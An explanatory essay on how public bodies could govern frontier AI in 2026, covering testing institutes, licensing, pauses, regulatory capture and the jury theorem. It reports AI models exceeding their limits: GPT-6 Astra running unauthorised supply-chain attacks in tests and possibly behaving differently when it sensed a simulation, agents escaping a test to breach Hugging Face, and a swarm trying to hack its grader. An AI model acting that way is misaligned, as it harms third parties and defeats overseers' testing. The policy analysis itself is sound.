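# Can government bodies govern frontier AI well, and when does giving them the power become dangerous?

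## Which public bodies govern AI and what powers they can be given

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Several governments now run institutes that test these models, and some legislators also want public bodies to license the models or pause work on the most advanced ones. Whether a public body can do this work, and when it becomes dangerous to let it, depend on what kind of body it is and what the law allows it to do.

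The release of GPT-6 Astra, a model from the US company OpenAI, shows how both questions arise. Before the release in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in a simulated cybersecurity exercise with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks turned off. Astra went outside the exercise, and in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. Complete attacks still occurred occasionally after AISI rewrote its instructions to forbid any action outside the local test environment. AISI also cautioned that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently because of them. Somebody had to decide whether to release the model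 based on evidence that was worrying but open to dispute.

The decision to release GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated the model "Critical", its own label for a system that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected targets without a person guiding each step. It also judged its safeguards good enough for release. Its in-house results looked better than AISI's. In one set of traps, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security vendor Socket, adds that OpenAI's technical documentation at launch described independent tests with simulated attacks and fake identities, but the launch announcement left them out. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned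 supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on 28 September, after the release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute does not approve or ban models, so it could not have blocked Astra anyway.

That same month OpenAI made the opposite choice and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company can evidently hold back its own model, but it is still unsettled who else should be able to block a release.

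### Five kinds of body

An advisory committee gives expert opinion, which whoever asked for it may ignore. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions one such group, the scientists led by Yoshua Bengio whose reports on the state of the science inform the international AI summits. A testing institute evaluates models itself but cannot forbid anything. One example is AISI, which is part of a British ministry. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

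A rule-making or licensing agency can bind companies. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, comes closest to being one for frontier AI. Strict licensing means nobody may train or release a model without a public body's prior approval. Belfield compares it with the approval regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

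An executive task force is a group of officials whom a head of government appoints and directs. In October 2026 President Trump created one, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate federal policy and write a report within 120 days, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration does not present it as a conventional regulator. However, one member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own enforcement powers.

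An international inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this for nuclear material, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lighter, federated international monitoring body, independent of the developers, that would look for AI systems out of human control, mainly using publicly available information.

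### The ladder of powers

What a public body can make others do matters more than its name, and the powers it can be given can be roughly ranked by strength. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes voluntary federal measures in the United States, state laws on reporting and audits, and bills in Congress that would go much further but have not passed.

| Power | What the body can do | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
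|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Learn of incidents or planned training runs from developers | California requires large developers to report critical incidents |
| Demand information | Compel answers, for example about security | The EU AI Office has this power |
| Test | Run its own experiments on a model | AISI does so with developers' consent |
| Publish | Tell the public what it found | AISI does so |
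| Set rules | Write standards that developers must meet | The EU has a code of practice, which companies choose whether to sign |
| Approve releases | Keep a model off the market until it agrees | Neither AISI nor CAISI has this power |
| Halt development | Stop one training run, or all runs above a limit | US bills with powers to suspend or shut down systems have not passed |

Belfield shows how a lower power can grow into a higher one. Developers begin by notifying the government of a large training run. Later they must submit a risk assessment, perhaps a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those made for nuclear power plants. Eventually the regulator has to approve the run before it starts. Test results follow a similar path. Companies first share their own results, then institutes such as AISI repeat the tests independently, and finally a regulator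 uses the results to decide whether a model can be released.

Belfield's scheme intrudes most on data centres. Operators would send auditors anonymised reports of how they use their chips. Auditors might also send cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was computing. Inspections could follow, regulators would halt runs that broke the rules, and governments would let only compliant developers amass the most advanced chips. Belfield presents the scheme as incremental and moderate. The early steps are, but legislators who vote for the notification duty should know that it can lead to these stronger controls.

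Public bodies with stronger powers tend to be more effective. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to take legacy systems offline and treat older risk assessments as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A licensing agency with the same result could have kept the model off the market until OpenAI improved its safeguards.

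The danger rises for the same reason. An official who can block an unsafe model can also block a safe one because its developer has annoyed a minister, or approve a risky one from a friendly company. The increase is uneven, though. Even a power to demand information can do harm if the agency leaks trade secrets, and a power to halt training is of little use if the agency cannot tell which runs to halt.

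Most public bodies that deal with frontier AI have limited powers, and even those are insecure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote, but a senior US official defended the practice as standing policy. If the report is right, one government's request was enough to keep another government's testers from accessing the models.

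The episode also shows that the ladder describes only legal powers. Governments can get much the same effect by asking, since few companies would treat a request that comes with a warning as optional. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

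US law on AI may soon change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that incoming committee chairs were promising to investigate AI companies but had not agreed on what form the work should take. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of support in both parties for mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches", but notes that the president can veto a bill and that Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Given those thresholds, the weaker powers look achievable, but licensing looks much harder to pass.

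### Delegation, discretion and the meaning of a pause

To move a body up the ladder, a legislature has to delegate. Delegation means that a legislature or government transfers a decision to a body that makes it on their behalf. The transfer is useful, rather than symbolic, if it comes with a serious mandate. A serious mandate here means a legal task that comes with staff, money, access to models and a duty on others to act on the findings or answer them. In the Astra case, AISI had the staff, and it had access by consent, but nobody had a duty to act on its findings or answer them. OpenAI did not have to reply to the 29.2% figure before the release, and no minister had to explain why the finding called for no action.

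Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case when no rule fixes the answer. Some discretion is unavoidable because rules about frontier AI go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building a test network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. A statute that tied approval to that test would have needed rewriting almost immediately.

In September 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic", referring to OpenAI's chief rival, because the company had "done what we asked". He was judging the company on its obedience, a standard no developer could have looked up beforehand. Two days later Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, maintained that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk" for defence. The two officials have different responsibilities, so their statements need not contradict each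 other. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) reports both statements and takes Lutnick's words from the news outlet Axios.

A pause is a halt, for a fixed or open term, to the development of AI above some level of capability. A law can impose it, or developers and governments can agree to it. OpenAI's two-week suspension of some of its frontier training in summer 2026 was not a pause in this sense, because the company could restart whenever its own conditions were met. In a legal pause, whoever sets the level, and later changes it, decides which companies have to stop. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so governments have used computing power as a proxy for capability. Belfield gives the common threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in training, and expects it to rise over time.

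### Concentration of power and the two ways to fail

Power is concentrated when one person, company or office can make highly consequential decisions that others cannot check or reverse. OpenAI's decision on Astra already comes fairly close to this, although courts, customers and state laws somewhat limit the company. Since some power is usually concentrated whichever option is chosen, the choice is mostly about who holds it and who can overrule them.

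The executive may hold power over frontier AI. A president who directs the body that controls releases can reward loyal companies and use the strongest models before anyone else sees them. The regulator may hold this power if only its own experts can interpret the evidence and judges and legislators defer to them. Companies may also hold it if the regulator keeps their rivals out. Belfield expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten companies, and he argues that compliance would cost them little compared with a training run. That is a fair answer on cost, but it does less to address the worry about chips, because his scheme would require newcomers to get permission to buy the chips they need. He also proposes a US-led public-private partnership, which could gather frontier training runs at a few secure sites and would combine government and company power. Belfield thinks such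 a project would be more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

A public body for AI can fail because it is too weak to stop the release of a model it has found to be dangerous. It can also fail because it is so strong that nobody can undo its mistakes or stop its abuses. The remedies for these failures conflict. Ministers can lend a weak body their authority, but they then have political control, the power to direct its findings or decisions, which they may use for good or bad reasons. Hearings and appeals restrain a strong body but also slow it down, in a field where a company may release a new flagship model every few months.

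Distance from industry protects against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public, but it can also limit access to evidence. Bollinger and colleagues want monitors to be independent of developers, yet they concede that companies hold many of the most telling signs that a system is out of control, for instance in internal logs. A body can also fail in both ways at once. An agency with the power to license but nobody able to test systems would have to rely on the companies' own documents or on an official's preferences, and it could still refuse any applicant it chose.

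Three positions on what to do about this have serious defenders. Supporters of a strong mandate object that AI companies now assess their own work on matters that affect everyone. They think a public body with staff, access and legal backing can check the companies, as public bodies check nuclear plants. In their view, such bodies are weak now because legislators chose to leave them weak, and legislators can reverse that choice.

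Sceptics of regulators expect an agency to know less than the companies it oversees, to start favouring those companies' interests, and to refuse to approve useful models because officials get the blame for harm and little credit for benefits. They think these faults would do more damage if the agency had more power.

Critics of a pause worry most about the state that enforces it. To halt frontier AI, a government must monitor chips and data centres and decide who gets an exemption and when the halt ends. It may use those powers for its own ends or keep them after the danger has passed.

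## The case for giving public bodies a serious mandate

Supporters of a strong mandate claim that a public body can do the work, and that somebody will decide which frontier models are safe enough whatever the legislature does. Critics should therefore compare a public body with the people who decide now, the executives of a few companies, who don't answer to voters. Accepting one claim doesn't require accepting the other. Someone may think regulators are clumsy and still prefer them to company executives, or think they are skilled and still not want them to have a veto.

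An accident in July 2026 lent support to both claims. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. The models escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and broke into another company's internal systems, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The other company was Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

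In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program grading their work. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is only one executive's forecast, but the breach itself is good evidence that a rich and expert company like OpenAI can lose track of its agents. It is weaker evidence that a public body would have prevented the attack, because an inspector would have had to be inside OpenAI while the test was running.

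### What a public body can do that a company cannot

A company that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Its safety staff may be as scrupulous as anyone, but every week of delay costs their employer money, and whoever approves the release knows roughly how much. Examiners in a ministry can go wrong for other reasons, but they have no sales target and earn the same salary whether the model comes out in March or June.

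A public body can also compare incidents across companies. Amodei says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face breach, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A company that sees one odd result has to guess whether it is a fluke, while a body that receives reports from every developer can check whether the same fault appears in models that different teams trained in different ways.

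AI companies cannot easily check each other's safety evidence, because it is full of trade secrets. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes how a domestic regulator can avoid this problem. Each company submits a safety case, including its secrets, to officials who are not competing and must keep it confidential. The companies can continue competing without merging or sharing their methods with each other.

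Governments have some of the knowledge needed to assess frontier models. Knowing what a hostile state can already do helps in judging whether a model would help it attack a power grid, and much of that information is classified. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. In November 2026 he and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

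The legal power to compel disclosure matters most when companies have bad news to report. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other civil society groups complain that AI companies have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Even well-meaning companies hold things back. In September 2026 Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI matched the promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes what the companies have done since but says that evaluators are not getting the full access the promise implied, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

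A company can narrow a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but a statute would make backing out more expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

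These advantages give a public body better evidence, but its members still have to draw the right conclusion from it. Governments often try to make that more likely by asking several experts instead of one.

### When a committee judges better than one person

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a result about majority votes, now known as the jury theorem. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network without human help. The voters must all have the same probability of being right, and they must judge independently, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If each voter's probability of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.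 If it is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and adding people lowers its chance further.

Suppose nine members are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are. The chance that five particular members are right and the other four wrong is 0.7<sup>5</sup> × 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.136%. There are 126 ways to choose the five, so the chance of exactly five correct votes is 17.2%. The table gives the same calculation for larger majorities, and for members who are each right only 40% of the time.

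| Correct votes out of nine | Ways to choose them | Chance if each member is right 70% of the time | Chance if each member is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 84 | 26.7% | 7.4% |
| 7 | 36 | 26.7% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 9 | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 1 | 4.0% | 0.03% |
| Correct majority (from unrounded figures) | | 90.1% | 26.7% |

If each expert is right 70% of the time, the vote is right about 90% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 27% of the time. Experts can be right less than half the time if their whole field makes the same mistake. For example, dangerous models might detect that they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra may have done, and behave well because of it. Even careful examiners will then tend to pass them, and a vote will make the error look like a consensus.

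Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in AI regulation. Suppose all nine members know only what they read in a dossier from the developer. The dossier points to the right answer in 75% of cases, and each member reads it correctly 90% of the time. A single member is then right 70% of the time, as before. That is 0.75 × 0.9 for reading a correct dossier correctly, plus 0.25 × 0.1 for misreading a misleading one and reaching the right answer by accident. A majority of the nine will almost never misread the dossier, but the dossier is misleading in a quarter of cases, so the committee is right only 75% of the time, and a committee of ninety-nine would do no better. If the members also share the same training and all read the dossier in the same way, the committee is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

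By contrast, if three members have separate evidence and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. A legislature that wants better decisions should therefore fund a second source of evidence before it adds seats to the committee. That source could be the body's own experiments, or reports from victims and whistleblowers. In July, for example, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it.

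The theorem also gives equal weight to approving a dangerous model and blocking a safe one, but a regulator may not want to. Suppose that any three of the nine members could block a model, and that each member is right 70% of the time about dangerous and safe models alike. The committee would stop 99.6% of dangerous models, up from 90% under majority rule, but it would also stop 54% of safe ones, up from 10%. The voting rule largely determines which error the body will make more often, which is a political choice that the legislature should make openly.

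### The MAUD Committee

In 1940 Britain asked a small committee of physicists to find out whether anyone could build an atomic bomb in time to affect the Second World War. In March of that year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Many physicists had assumed it would take tons of uranium. Their memorandum reached Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the government, and in April the group that became the MAUD Committee began to meet under George Thomson.

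The committee produced its own evidence. University teams in Liverpool, Oxford, Birmingham and Cambridge measured how uranium behaved and studied how to separate its isotopes. Thomson began as a sceptic. Security rules at first kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee examining their idea because they were enemy aliens, but the committee later brought them into its technical work.

In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, backed the project at the end of August, and that autumn the government set up an organisation with the cover name Tube Alloys to run it.

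The MAUD Committee's findings, which led to a national programme in Britain, had also gone to Washington. There, Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, locked them in his safe without showing them to his members. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the MAUD Committee, discovered this when he flew to the United States in August 1941, and he lobbied leading American scientists until they took the matter up. Such delays are why a serious mandate requires others to respond to a public body's findings.

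The MAUD Committee's work supports the claim that a few well-chosen scientists, with laboratories and a clear question, can quickly tell a government something it badly needs to know. The committee was right that a bomb was possible but too optimistic about the date. The first bomb was not ready until July 1945, and building it took an American programme on a scale the committee had not foreseen. An AI body might likewise be better at finding out what a model can do than at predicting when the next danger will arrive.

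Regulation is harder in other ways. Thomson's committee answered one question once, whereas an AI regulator has to answer again for every new model. The committee faced no company lawyers, and nobody who controlled the evidence stood to lose a product launch if it found the truth. The government also wanted what the committee recommended, so MAUD never faced a regulator's real test, which is telling a government, or an industry that the government favours, to give something up. MAUD is also not a model of accountability. Churchill kept the project from Parliament and from most of his own cabinet, so the case is evidence that public experts can be competent, but not that the public can control them.

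### The power that companies already hold

The second claim starts from something the companies concede. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks, which he calls a fragmented system of private governance. Executives choose what to train, how much testing is enough and when to release, and their mistakes can harm people who are not customers and have not agreed to anything.

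Voters cannot dismiss an AI company's chief executive. Shareholders sometimes can, but they mostly care about the company's value. Employees might also act as a check. In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable to the public. They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as The Hill reported.

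An official with the same power would at least work under rules that others can enforce. A legislature can cut an agency's budget or call its head to testify, a court can overturn its decisions, and voters can remove the government that appointed its leaders. Supporters conclude that delegation puts a power that already exists under these checks. Karpf's argument does not depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity. He agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast the whole industry should move.

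Carlsmith similarly argues that if a private company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing every human being, the law should demand a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would bar the company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards.

The argument from company power has a gap, because giving officials power over AI does not necessarily take it away from executives. A new agency may take over decisions that companies now make, or it may leave those decisions with the companies and add some of its own. Which happens depends on what the law transfers, and the people who called for public control in 2026 were asking for quite different things.

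### What supporters asked for in 2026

Much of the pressure came from inside the companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. A day later Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,200.

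The letter warns that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't require anyone to slow down now. The signatories want governments to be able to slow development if they ever need to, which is a much smaller request than a licensing agency. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI's endorsement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the need for pacing at "some point in the future".

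By September Amodei wanted the slowdown to begin. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. His plan has three steps.

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of others.
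- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and the general pace of development, along with speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that, because laws take time, companies should meanwhile work together to set voluntary standards. Companies would therefore still set the rules, at least until the legislation passed.

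Amodei made his clearest request for a public veto in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, using the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. Amodei added that the law must guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, so he evidently sees the danger in the power he wants to create.

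OpenAI moved in the same direction. In June its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In August the company asked California to add rules to its AI safety law. Fortune (2026) noted that this broke with the usual assumption that companies prefer less regulation. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Lehane wants the requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. Critics still suspect that such rules protect the leading companies.

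ARI and its fellow signatories go further than either company in wanting the government to write the safety standards itself. They believe voluntary arrangements give evaluators only as much access as the companies allow.

### Carlsmith's argument and its costs

Carlsmith explains more fully why restraint needs an authority above the competitors. He imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Each believes that the risk of human extinction is 50% if it gets there first and 60% if its rival does, so racing looks like the better choice if the rival is racing. But suppose the risk is only 10% when neither side races. A country whose rival holds back would then raise the risk from 10% to 50% by racing, and winning may well not be worth that.

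Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, so the outcome depends on trust. The same reasoning can apply to companies, and within one country a government can give them reason to trust each other by making restraint compulsory for all of them. No authority has equivalent power over the United States and China. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though he is fairly pessimistic about both.

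Carlsmith acknowledges that delay would postpone the benefits of safe AI, possibly including cures for diseases that people are dying of now. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% that something other than AI destroys civilisation or its future. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks delay could easily achieve that reduction each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. For the same reason, he criticises advocates who would keep restrictions in place until somebody can almost prove that AI is safe.

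Others may also catch up with a leading developer who stops. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Governments could slow this down by policing research as well as chips, but he calls the surveillance needed to be nearly certain of preventing it "extremely scary".

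His greatest worry is concentrated power, mainly from international schemes that merge AI development into a single project or rely on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. Democracies that hold back might also lose ground to authoritarian states. He is less troubled by a domestic regulator, because governments already decide whether companies may sell new aircraft and drugs. That comparison is slightly too reassuring, because a drug regulator rarely has to rule on a product that its own government wants to use against foreign enemies.

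### Does oversight weaken the companies or give them a partner?

Carlsmith's main safeguard is to separate regulating AI from building it. The FAA certifies aircraft without building any, and it doesn't restrict manufacturing to one company. An AI regulator on the same lines would tell companies to stop or go ahead, without developing or controlling the models itself. This would reduce the companies' power while giving the state little new power beyond the veto.

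The US government does not fit this picture well. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations. That same month the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The government was restricting Anthropic while relying on it. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would also review covered models before release. It would see each company's most capable hacking tools before the public did and, unlike the FAA, would have its own reasons to want what it reviewed.

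Politics can also bring the government and AI companies closer together. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that sees AI as a race has a reason to favour the leading companies, and a veto over releases gives it a way to do so.

The companies are also helping to write the law. Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises it. Only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. These limits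 would make it hard for an official to punish a company out of spite, but also hard for anyone to block one of Anthropic's own models.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei's second essay, as quoted by thezvi, says that a federal bill should be primarily a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The exceptions may be important. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate draft from Senate negotiators would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. ARI wants Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. If a new federal power replaces existing checks, executives could answer to fewer people than before.

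One way to test these proposals is to ask whether they would have reached the Hugging Face breach, the event that supporters cite most.

| Proposal | Who could stop a system | Would the power to stop have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Doubtful, since the actual damage was far below the bill's threshold |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department through its rules, on the NSA's recommendations | Probably not, since the review comes before release and the breach began with an unreleased model |
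| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Probably not, since the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties |

Lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but all three proposals focus mainly on models that companies sell or are about to sell, and the accident happened during development. Embedded evaluators and a broad duty to report incidents would have addressed the problem more directly. They would also take some power from executives without giving officials a veto they could use for other purposes.

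The second claim is therefore much stronger for the powers to inspect and demand reports than for the power to approve releases. If a department buys and uses the same models that it approves, oversight may well create a second centre of power with good reasons to cooperate with the first. Congress would be the obvious body to oversee such a department. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

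## The case that regulators will be weak, captured or too cautious

Sceptics of regulators can accept much of the case for a mandate and still doubt that an agency would make better decisions than AI executives, who hold a great deal of power and profit from releasing their models early. An agency may be ignorant, slow, captured or too cautious. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

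### The knowledge gap and the speed gap

A government inspector usually sees a model near the end of its development. The company has the training logs, the abandoned versions and the engineers who remember why they changed something. Even if it answers every question truthfully, the inspector can miss important information because they don't know what to ask. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect the public to keep depending on large developers for its understanding of frontier risks for the foreseeable future, even under robust regulation.

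The gap can distort policy even when nobody lies or takes a bribe. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, summarises the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in complex industries such as finance, ambiguous information and a lack of expertise can stop even a well-meaning regulator from making good policy. Officials who need an industry's help to understand its products tend to write rules the industry finds acceptable. This looks much like corruption from outside, but replacing the officials wouldn't fix it.

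A frontier AI company may not understand its own systems either, and an inspector can't get information from the company that it doesn't have. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous traits, if they arise, are likely to do so during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Companies also release new models every few months, while legislatures can take years to pass a law. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose "models", which was a reasonable word when legislators drafted it. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that the word had already become a liability, because systems and agents built from models might replace models as important sources of risk. The Act's provisions on general-purpose AI were not due to take effect until that summer. A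 government can move faster by executive order, but the next government can cancel the order just as fast. President Biden issued his main order on frontier AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. His central claim was that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation and the state runs that regulation mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on Stigler, but people have associated him with the idea ever since.

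Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry with political influence could ask the state for cash, but new firms would then enter the business to share it, so the industry does better to ask the state to keep new firms out. His example was the US quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive if newcomers hadn't been able to claim a share.

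The public puts up with this because each person loses so little. Five billion dollars spread across roughly 200 million Americans came to about $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy. The refiners had far more at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists. A politician who turns down ten industries faces ten well-funded campaigns to elect someone more obliging, while the voters who gained a few dollars from each refusal hardly notice.

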